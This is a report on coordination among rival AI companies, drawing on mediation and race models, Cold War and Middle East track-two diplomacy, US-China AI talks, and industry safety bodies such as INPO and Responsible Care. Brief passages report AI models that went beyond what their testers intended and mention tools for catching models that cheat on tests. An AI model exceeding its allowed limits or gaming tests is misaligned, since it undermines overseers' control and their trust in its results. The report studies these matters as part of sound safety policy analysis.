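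Fey and Ramsay proved that the same holds however biased or impartial the mediator is and however many private meetings she holds. Their proof assumes that she has no information of her own, that she can't reward or punish anyone, and that either side can reject any settlement. It also assumes that the secret is about something, such as the cost of fighting, that directly affects only the side that knows it.

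Fey and Ramsay cited an estimate by the political scientist Burcu Savun that mediators with no independent information had a 1.4% chance of success, and those with a lot had a 39.7% chance. When Fey and Ramsay reanalysed 688 disputes, mostly from after 1945, mediators who only carried messages had no statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while arbitration and conciliation did. But the estimates were 0.39 for carrying messages and 0.68 for arbitration and conciliation, with standard errors of 0.46 and 0.33, so the data can't show that either worked better. In a laboratory experiment they cited, mediators who carried messages made agreement more likely but didn't improve the outcome for the parties.

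The theorem covers a mediator such as an investor who goes back and forth between two chief executives, telling each how much the other fears a race. It does not cover an embedded evaluator, because she can read the training records herself.

### When keeping a secret prevents a fight

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a dispute in which each side knows only its own strength. Each side's strength also affects its rival, since a strong opponent is more dangerous to fight. The paper finds that a mediator can do better than direct talks in such a dispute, even if she knows only what the parties tell her.

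In one case that fits their formulas, two rivals dispute something worth 1, and fighting would destroy a fifth of it. Each rival is strong with probability 0.4 and knows only its own strength. If rivals of equal strength fight, each expects to get 0.4. If a strong rival fights a weak one, the strong one expects 0.6 and the weak one 0.2. Each rival privately reports its strength to the mediator, who responds as follows.

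| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes half each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.6 for the strong rival and 0.4 for the weak one three times in four, and half each otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes half each 37.5% of the time, and otherwise quits, so that they fight |

A strong rival that is offered half doesn't know whether its opponent is weak or strong. With these numbers the two are equally likely, so fighting would earn it an average of (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. The mediator is offering the same amount, so the strong rival can accept. A weak rival averages 0.47 whether it tells the truth or pretends to be strong, so it has no reason to lie. The two sides fight only when both are strong and the mediator quits, which happens 10% of the time.

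If the rivals tell each other their strength directly, a strong one always learns when its opponent is weak and insists on 0.6. Weak rivals then have more to gain by bluffing. To discourage bluffing, talks between two sides that both claim to be strong must break down five times in six instead of five times in eight, and the chance of a fight rises to about 13%.

Hörner and colleagues also found that, in their model, an arbitrator who can force both sides to accept a ruling does no better than a mediator who manages information well. But the mediator must be willing to quit when both sides claim to be strong, because otherwise every weak rival would bluff. If she can't commit to that, mediation may be no better than direct talks. In Kydd's trust model too, a mediator who will do anything for an agreement is a poor one.

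Whether AI companies need a confidential go-between depends partly on what they are hiding. If a company is hiding how badly it wants to avoid a race, it would do just as well speaking for itself. If it is hiding a much stronger unreleased model, a go-between who keeps the model secret could get its rival to agree to terms that the two companies couldn't reach face to face.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

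*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) describes a race in which information does harm. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything necessary). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The teams may also dislike each other, and the more they do, the worse each finds a rival's safe victory compared with its own.

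Suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead, because if it went any higher, the other team could overtake it by doing less safety work. The average lead is 1/3, so the average risk is 67%. If the lead is only 0.05, the risk is 95%.

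Public information helps when one team is far ahead, since a team with a lead of 0.8 can see that it has time to be careful. Goodwill also helps. If each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the risk falls to zero when neither team knows either one's capability and to about 42% when both capabilities are public.

In the model, the winner takes everything, safety work always slows a team down, and the teams choose once, at the same time, without negotiating. Because these teams can't make promises, the model gives no reason to avoid telling companies that a rival is keeping one. It does suggest that an intermediary should be careful about telling them who is ahead. This could be difficult. If companies agree to run extra tests on any AI model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, telling rivals that a company has run those tests also reveals how far it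 has got.

### What the models leave out

The players in these models know the rules and the payoffs, even if they don't know each other's secrets. AI executives, however, don't know how likely a disaster is, and they may disagree about whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

Most of the models also have only two parties, but six companies signed the White House accord. Suppose slowing down is worthwhile for a company only if all five others do so too, with the payoffs in the first table. A mediator who is right about each rival 80% of the time, with independent errors, is right about all five only 33% of the time. To raise the company's confidence to 2/3, she would have to be right about each rival 92% of the time.

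The models treat each company as a single person who makes one decision. A real slowdown would last months, and a chief executive who meant to keep the promise might lose an argument with investors halfway through. The models also allow the mediator to be biased or dishonest, but leave out the possibility that someone pays her, hacks her laptop or offers her a job.

The payoffs also ignore everyone except the parties and the mediator. In the game of chicken, two companies that both withhold a model earn more than if they both released it, whether the model is dangerous or cheap and useful. A mediator who helped them keep good products off the market would therefore count as a success.

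## What has unofficial diplomacy between hostile states achieved?

Decades before the AI companies, hostile governments faced the same problem. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have accepted some limits on nuclear weapons if it had been sure that the other would keep to them. Their official negotiators could hardly explore possible limits, because the other side would treat anything they said as an offer. Some private citizens, who could speak more freely, did explore them.

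In a 1981 article, *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, the American diplomat Joseph Montville and the psychiatrist William Davidson introduced the term "track-two diplomacy" for unofficial talks between well-connected private people from opposing states, meant to inform official policy. Track one is official diplomacy. Montville and Davidson thought governments needed both, because leaders have to prepare for the worst an enemy might do, while private citizens are free to find out whether the enemy is really that hostile.

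Participants in unofficial diplomacy are usually retired diplomats, retired military officers, scientists and academics. Meetings that serving officials join in a private capacity are called track 1.5. Most meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. Nobody speaks for a government, so a retired general can suggest that his side might accept a certain limit, and his government can deny it.

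Participants then bring ideas into official policy by briefing ministers when they get home, publishing proposals, or taking government jobs. This works best if they have influence, but the closer they are to a minister, the more likely they are to repeat the minister's position.

### Pugwash and Dartmouth

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences continued for decades, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project and helped found the conferences.

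One Pugwash idea reached a head of government within three months. An underground nuclear test can look like a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would need few visitors. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three of these stations and two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven. The 1963 test ban treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

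From the mid-1960s, Western participants in Pugwash also argued that missile defences would only prompt the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when American officials put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives scientists' contacts across the Iron Curtain substantial credit for changing Soviet policy. He attributes their influence to the structure of the Soviet state, where few people could get a hearing from the leaders but someone who did could change policy quickly. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) puts more weight on American strategists, who worked out the theory of arms control, won over their own government and then spread the ideas to the Soviets, partly through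 meetings like Pugwash. But the Soviets had another reason to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972: they feared that the Americans would build a better missile defense. The scientists may have supplied an argument for something that Soviet leaders were coming to want anyway.

The Dartmouth Conference began in 1960, when the magazine editor Norman Cousins brought prominent Americans and Soviets together at Dartmouth College. Its members included politicians, writers and bankers as well as scientists. They discussed the whole relationship between the two countries, so the conference's effect on any one policy is hard to trace. Its clearest result came after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 members of its task force on regional conflicts began a dialogue between the sides in Tajikistan's civil war, a year before the United Nations started official talks. Some participants later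 joined the official delegations, and the parties made peace in 1997.

### American instruments at a Soviet test site

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because, it argued, nobody could reliably check whether the Soviets were complying. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to test that claim. Each side would have three seismic stations near the other's main test site, in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Private donors paid for much of the work. Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, was also an adviser to Gorbachev.

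By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. American officials had long doubted that the Soviets would ever admit such instruments. The recordings also helped seismologists estimate the size of Soviet tests. They judge an explosion's size by the strength of its tremor, but rock carries tremors much better in some places than in others, so they need to measure the rock near the site. In 1987 Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of ten to twenty tonnes so that the Americans could calibrate their instruments. The instruments detected these explosions, which were far smaller than even a one-kiloton nuclear test, equivalent to a thousand tonnes of explosive.

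But the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987 and required the Americans to switch their instruments off during the tests, so the stations never did the monitoring that a treaty would have required. An AI company could similarly give an embedded evaluator generous access until the week of an important training run, then withdraw it.

Government scientists then took over. In 1988 American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear test at the other's site, and in 1990 the two countries ratified a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Evangelista credits the unofficial scientists with helping to make these steps possible. Gorbachev already wanted to end testing, so their project probably showed him how to prove his good faith more than it changed his mind.

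The NRDC's scientists came home with measurements that the other side couldn't easily have faked and that American officials could check. This made them different from the message-carriers in Fey and Ramsay's model, who add nothing to direct talks.

### Oslo

After a peace conference in Madrid in 1991, Israeli and Palestinian delegations met in Washington for months with little progress. Israel refused to deal openly with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and Israeli law barred citizens from meeting its members. In December 1992 Yair Hirschfeld, an Israeli academic, met Ahmed Qurei, a senior PLO official, in London anyway. Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran a Norwegian research institute, offered them somewhere private to talk. In January 1993, just as Israel repealed the ban, Hirschfeld and his colleague Ron Pundak began meeting Qurei's team in Norway. Yossi Beilin, Israel's deputy foreign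 minister, knew about the talks and could have disowned them.

The two academics and the PLO team had produced a draft by the spring. In May, after about five months of unofficial talks, Israel sent the head of its foreign ministry to take over, and the talks became official but stayed secret. Israel and the PLO signed the agreement at the White House on 13 September 1993, days after recognising each other.

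The agreement gave Palestinians limited self-government for a five-year interim period and postponed the hardest questions: Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements and borders. The violence continued, the settlements grew, and in 1995 an Israeli extremist murdered the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. The deadline for a final settlement passed in 1999, talks at Camp David failed in July 2000, and a Palestinian uprising began that September.

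People still disagree about how much of this to blame on the way the agreement was reached. The historian Hilde Henriksen Waage argued in *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* (2005) that Norway, a small country with no power over either side, could keep the talks going only by working largely within Israel's limits, so the result favored the stronger party. Secrecy let a handful of people make concessions they could never have made in public, but their opponents at home had no part in the agreement and felt no duty to support it. If AI executives secretly agreed to slow down, their investors and engineers might also feel no duty to support the agreement.

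### How much reaches the official talks?

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman ran workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s. A few people from each side spent several days with academics, who asked them to explain their side's needs and fears and then to look for solutions that met both sides' needs. Kelman kept out the press and didn't ask participants to reach an agreement. In a 1995 article he argued that this work had helped prepare for the Oslo accord by training people who later negotiated, producing ideas and improving the political mood. Some participants did become negotiators or advisers. But Kelman was assessing his own work, and he picked people who were already likely to rise in politics, so some would probably have become negotiators anyway.

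Researchers call the movement of ideas and people into official talks "transfer". Esra Çuhadar's *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009) compared unofficial Israeli-Palestinian work on water and on Jerusalem, and traced what reached the official negotiations. Some of the work did, but transfer differed between the two subjects, and productive meetings did not always influence the negotiations.

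In *Talking to the Enemy*, a 2007 RAND study, Dalia Dassa Kaye examined unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia. She found that the talks mainly changed how participants thought, and did much less to spread those ideas to a wider public or turn them into policy. The obstacles included participants with too little influence, hostile domestic politics and regional crises. She thought such talks could still be worthwhile if people did not judge them only by whether they produced breakthroughs.

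The famous cases make track two look more successful than it is. Historians write about Oslo because it produced an agreement, and rarely about the many seminars that produced only a report. A government that doesn't want to negotiate can also point to such talks as proof of openness. The Soviet authorities decided which of their scientists could travel to the Pugwash conferences, and in the early 1960s staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. A participant from a closed state might have been sincere, under instructions, or both, and the Western participants couldn't always tell which.

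### American and Chinese experts on AI

Unofficial US-Chinese talks about AI began before most governments took much interest in the subject. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, has spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security, according to *From Geneva* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Brookings has long worked on the subject with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing.

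The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest thing AI has to Pugwash. They bring together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, and first met in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents.

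AI companies have joined such talks too. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, at meetings convened by the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation. The meetings brought rival companies together, although they were meant to reduce the divide between two countries.

Official diplomacy between the United States and China on AI achieved little for a long time. Officials held one formal meeting on AI in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial groups had discussed that subject for years, but this doesn't prove the presidents got the idea from them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes recent dealings between the two governments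 as having produced little but frustration.

### Where the hotline came from

In May 2026 President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and afterwards told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Within six days, after Xi visited Washington, both governments had confirmed the plan. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

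No public document credits an unofficial channel with any part in this. Neither announcement mentions one, and press accounts describe a US government proposal that came out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the September AI talks as part of trade and economic consultations. According to a Fudan University commentary citing Reuters, the trade teams had taken over the subject because they already met often, whereas diplomats and science officials had shaped the earlier round.

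The experts mostly appear in this account afterwards. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the Tsinghua centre, welcomed the idea in September as an American suggestion. In October a Brookings panel discussed how to make the new dialogue practical, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). In November Bessent explained the plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs track-two dialogues of its own (NCUSCR, 2026, *Summarizing Shenzhen*).

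Some circumstantial evidence supports a link. The scientists in Venice had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, and people in such dialogues often advise officials. But Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, so an official could easily have thought of one without the dialogues.

Recent events also gave both governments reasons to act. Over the summer, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had all gone beyond what their testers intended. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) instead points to a CNN report that an AI system had wrongly told American analysts in the spring that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The commentary infers a connection because CNN published the story two days before Bessent met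 He, but acknowledges that neither government has linked the two. The timing is weak evidence, especially as the two presidents had already agreed in May to hold talks.

Citing the hotline as a success for track two is currently a guess, though evidence of an unofficial contribution could still emerge. Historians learned much of what they know about Pugwash's influence from memoirs and archives that appeared decades later.

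It is not yet clear how much the US-China hotline will achieve. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A week later the public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Washington had just tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

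Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the new plan also leaves out the private sector. Companies run the models, so a government will often depend on a company to report an incident before it can warn the other side.

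### From states to companies

Some of this history applies to rival AI companies. Their safety researchers could explore an idea under the Chatham House Rule before any executive had to defend it. Evangelista's account of Soviet politics also fits a company whose founder makes the big decisions. An adviser there may need to convince only the founder, though the founder can reverse a decision as quickly as they made it.

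The NRDC's project is probably a better model for the companies than Pugwash. Soviet and American physicists had few other chances to talk, whereas AI executives can phone each other. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82*. The companies lack a way to see what a rival is training, and a seminar can't supply that.

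Profit makes talks between companies harder to trust than talks between states. Both can use safety talks to learn about their rivals, and former American officials argued in July that such talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But a company can turn what it learns into sales within weeks, and many of the researchers taking part own shares in their employers. As in Kydd's model, a go-between would also have to convince each company that she would not welcome its slowing down alone.

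Unlike the American and Soviet negotiators who agreed to build fewer missiles, companies that agree to release fewer models may break several competition laws. Private meetings with no minutes protected the Israelis and Palestinians in Norway, but similar meetings between companies could look like evidence of a cartel.

The companies also have much less time. Pugwash scientists argued about missile defence for most of a decade before the 1972 treaty, while Amodei's essay in September warned of a disaster within six to twelve months. AI researchers can also move to a rival company. A Soviet physicist went home from Pugwash to the same institute, where the authorities monitored him, but an AI researcher who impresses a rival's staff at a private safety meeting may be working for that rival by the next meeting.

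## What happened when rivals in other industries set up a common body?

Private talks don't oblige either side to change anything. Competing companies have sometimes gone further and set up a permanent body with its own staff and budget. Four American examples had very different results. SEMATECH was a research consortium of chipmakers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants for the utilities that run them. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools airlines' safety data, and Responsible Care is the chemical industry's code of conduct.

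| Body | What passes through it | Who pays | Who can punish | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Research on making chips | Members and, at first, the government | Nobody | Members' research spending against other chipmakers' |
| INPO | Inspection reports and a grade for each plant | Nuclear utilities | Fellow chief executives, insurers and, behind them, the regulator | Performance of the whole industry |
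| ASIAS | Flight data and crews' reports, without names | The aviation regulator | Nobody, by design | Safety of the whole industry |
| Responsible Care | Codes of practice and companies' assessments of themselves | Chemical companies | The trade association, by expulsion | Members' pollution and accidents against non-members' |

### Chipmakers who learned to share

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies were taking the chip market from American ones, and in 1987 fourteen American producers responded by founding SEMATECH. According to the National Academies, it started with a budget of about $200 million, and its members made up about three quarters of the American industry. The government paid nearly half of the budget.

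The members did not trust each other at first. For *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995) observed the consortium, interviewed participants and read its records. They describe early disorder, followed by the growth of a "moral community" whose members contributed without expecting a particular favour in return. IBM and AT&T were early contributors, each handing over one of its own manufacturing processes. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel who was respected across the industry, agreed to run the consortium. Member companies also lent it engineers, who worked beside people from rival firms.

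It helped that SEMATECH's members changed what they shared. They had planned to develop production methods together, but each company guarded its own methods closely. They turned instead to the machines they all bought from outside suppliers, since better machines helped every member without revealing any company's methods. A SEMATECH manager later told Silicon Semiconductor that the key was finding the line between what companies can work on together and what has to stay competitive.

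Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested how the SEMATECH consortium affected its members' research spending. Members should have spent more if the consortium committed them to research they would otherwise have underfunded because rivals would copy the results, and less if it saved the fourteen companies from paying for the same experiments. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip firms and found that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year in total. A later review, *SEMATECH Revisited*, treats the effect as small and only marginally significant. Avoiding duplicate work is a good reason to pool research, so a cut like that doesn't mean the consortium failed, but it weakens the case for a subsidy. Government auditors had been more favorable in 1992, when, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, they concluded that such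 a consortium could help improve an industry's technology.

Federal funding later ended, foreign companies joined, and in 2015 SEMATECH merged into a state university in New York. SEMATECH never had to make members act against their own interests. AI companies could probably cooperate in much the same way to share tools for catching models that cheat on tests. Coordinating a delayed release is harder, because a company may gain by breaking its promise to wait.

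### Nuclear utilities that grade each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and before the end of the year the nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. As the title suggests, the utilities cooperated because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

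INPO sends inspectors to every plant, some from its own staff and some on loan from other utilities. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years (*Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, Oil & Gas Journal). Each plant gets a numerical grade and a confidential report. Chief executives must then attend a meeting about the evaluations, where they answer to their peers for a bad one. Michael Morris, chairman of a company with both nuclear and coal plants, said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units and knew less about the coal ones (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, Claims Journal, 2010).

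If embarrassment doesn't work, INPO can escalate. In a presentation on how it operates, Wallace (2011) said that it follows up as far as the company's board, that executives have lost their jobs, and that its pressure can lead to a plant shutting down. A plant's grade also affects its insurance premium. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, but a review by senior executives left it with more power.

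The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, had criticised the plant's management for years, to little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's leadership was at fault, and the top two executives soon left.

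American plants became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor produced around 60% of the electricity it could have produced. Slides by Ellis, a former head of INPO, put the median at about 91% in every year from 2007 to 2014. Reliability usually goes with safety, but they are not the same thing. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules after the accident and all the utilities joined INPO, leaving researchers no non-members to compare them with.

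INPO now has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan, as Gallier (2026) reported in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. Just under 70% of stations need only the lightest of its four levels of monitoring, and it hopes to raise that to 90% by 2030. The utilities still pay for it, and their chief executives still make up its board. In May 2026 the NRC published the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which it prepared with INPO.

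### How airlines pool their data

Airlines hold a great deal of information about near misses, and they have good reason to hide it. A competitor could use it in advertising, a lawyer could use it in court, and the regulator could use it to impose a fine. In October 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched ASIAS to get round this. The data takes the following path:

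1. An airline collects digital recordings from its flights, along with reports in which crews voluntarily describe mistakes and hazards.
2. The airline contributes this material to ASIAS. NBAA (2017), the business aviation association, explains that the programme then strips out anything that would identify the operator.
3. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds the stripped data and pools it across airlines.
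4. MITRE's analysts combine the pool with radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures.
5. Committees of government and industry experts receive the findings and decide what to change. Airlines learn about the risk but not which of them reported it.

Suppose crews at five airlines each get a few low-altitude warnings while approaching the same airport. Each airline, seeing only its own warnings, may blame its pilots. Pooling the data would show that the approach route is the problem, and the FAA could redesign it.

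The FAA pays for all this, but ASIAS's founders guaranteed that everyone would use the data only to improve safety. They also made the system non-punitive, so airlines don't risk a fine by contributing. Even so, Flight Safety Foundation found that operators invited to join worried about misuse of their data. The programme started with four airlines and is still running. By its fifteenth anniversary, MITRE counted 46 airlines, which together flew over 99% of American airline operations.

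It is hard to tell how much safer ASIAS has made flying. MITRE's *Global Safety Data Aggregation Processing* (2021) quotes a former head of the FAA who credited ASIAS with contributing directly to the country's safety record. It also reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but ASIAS existed for only about the last year of that period. Better aircraft, new rules and an earlier government-industry safety team account for most of the drop. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* measures the program's output more directly, counting 19 safety improvements that came out of the data.

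The anonymity ASIAS gives airlines would be hard to copy in AI. When 46 airlines contribute, a reader can't easily guess whose mistake a finding describes. With six AI companies, and sometimes only one whose model could have done what the finding describes, removing the company's name hides very little. Anonymous data also can't show whether a company has kept a promise, so a body like ASIAS could warn AI companies about a new kind of failure but could not verify that they had slowed down.

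### Chemical companies that promised to do better

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 58% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of the chemical industry, up from 40% ten years earlier, and most of them did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

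The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices. A code might require a company to keep reducing waste, but the company decided by how much. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

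Many chemical firms never joined, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each type of factory in each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

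When the programme began, members polluted more than comparable firms and were larger and better known. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. In the firm-level estimates, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rate rose by about 2. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement relative to each firm's sector was no longer statistically significant. They found no sign that joining helped, but they could not be sure that it made any firm worse.

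Their explanation is that membership made it hard for outsiders to tell dirty firms from careful ones, so the dirty firms escaped some of the pressure to improve.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox had not properly accounted for firms choosing whether to join. For example, the firms with most trouble cutting pollution might join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To correct for this, they predicted each plant's membership partly from the circumstances of other plants with the same owner, which should not directly affect its own pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation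 Reduce Pollution?*, the increase was 7–9% and appeared in only some versions of the analysis, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Neither paper found an overall benefit.

Responsible Care failed to cut emissions, but membership appears to have prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. Companies may have had more reason to prevent explosions, which destroy their own plants and kill their own workers, than to cut emissions, which they would have paid for while their neighbours got the benefit.

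In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports that this had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either. One likely reason is that the certifiers examine a company's management procedures, and a plant with excellent procedures can still have high emissions.

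This is discouraging for the White House accord, which also relies on outside auditors and attaches no penalty to what they find.

The American Chemistry Council still makes Responsible Care a condition of membership. The council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (July 2026) reports that members' rate of workplace injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017. It also claims that members are three times as safe as the chemical industry as a whole. These are the industry's own figures, and they don't account for the possibility that safer firms are more likely to join.

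### What the better bodies had in common

Nuclear utilities and chemical companies both feared accidents at other companies in their industry. That fear is the usual explanation for INPO's success, but it did not make chemical companies cut pollution any faster. The difference is in how an accident at one company hurts the others. A chemical company suffers mainly through public opinion, and King and Lenox pointed out that a trade association can try to improve public perception instead of reducing pollution. A utility also stood to pay, because under the Price-Anderson Act every reactor operator in the country has to contribute if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The NRC calls these contributions retrospective premiums.

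AI companies are somewhere in between. If Amodei is right about botnets, one company's runaway model could directly damage its rivals' systems, but the rivals would not automatically have to pay for the harm it did to everyone else.

INPO also differs from Responsible Care in having a credible sanction. SEMATECH and ASIAS worked without one because their members gained by taking part as long as enough others did, as in the assurance game. Pollution control is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because a chemical company does best when the others clean up and it shares in the industry's better reputation without cleaning up itself. AI companies could therefore exchange warnings and test methods through a body with no power to punish, but they would probably need a body with that power to limit the pace of development.

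Narrow scope also seems to help. One reason Ellis gave for INPO's success is that it concentrates on nuclear safety "and nothing else". ASIAS promised to use its data for a single purpose, and SEMATECH did better after it stopped trying to pool its members' secrets. Responsible Care, by contrast, belonged to an association whose main business was protecting the industry from regulation. In the oil industry, the obvious home for a safety body was also the main lobbyist. The commission on the 2010 oil spill objected to combining the two roles, but the industry put its new safety centre there anyway. The evidence for narrow scope is weaker than for sanctions, since the bodies differed in many other ways.

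### Was it really the regulator?

A sceptic could attribute the successful cases mainly to the government. Rees himself described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, years of private criticism achieved little until the NRC acted.

Critics at the time, however, thought the NRC was weak. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC commissioner complaining in 1985 that the agency was eager to stymie its own ability to do its job. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, gives a financial explanation instead. He thinks the utilities founded INPO because the Price-Anderson Act had made them each other's insurers, and a plant outside INPO could hardly have got insurance.

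Even in Devanney's argument, the government plays a part, because Congress created that shared liability. The NRC was useful to INPO because it had the power to close a plant, which no trade association has. It did not need to be good at inspecting plants, since INPO's inspectors could tell it where to look.

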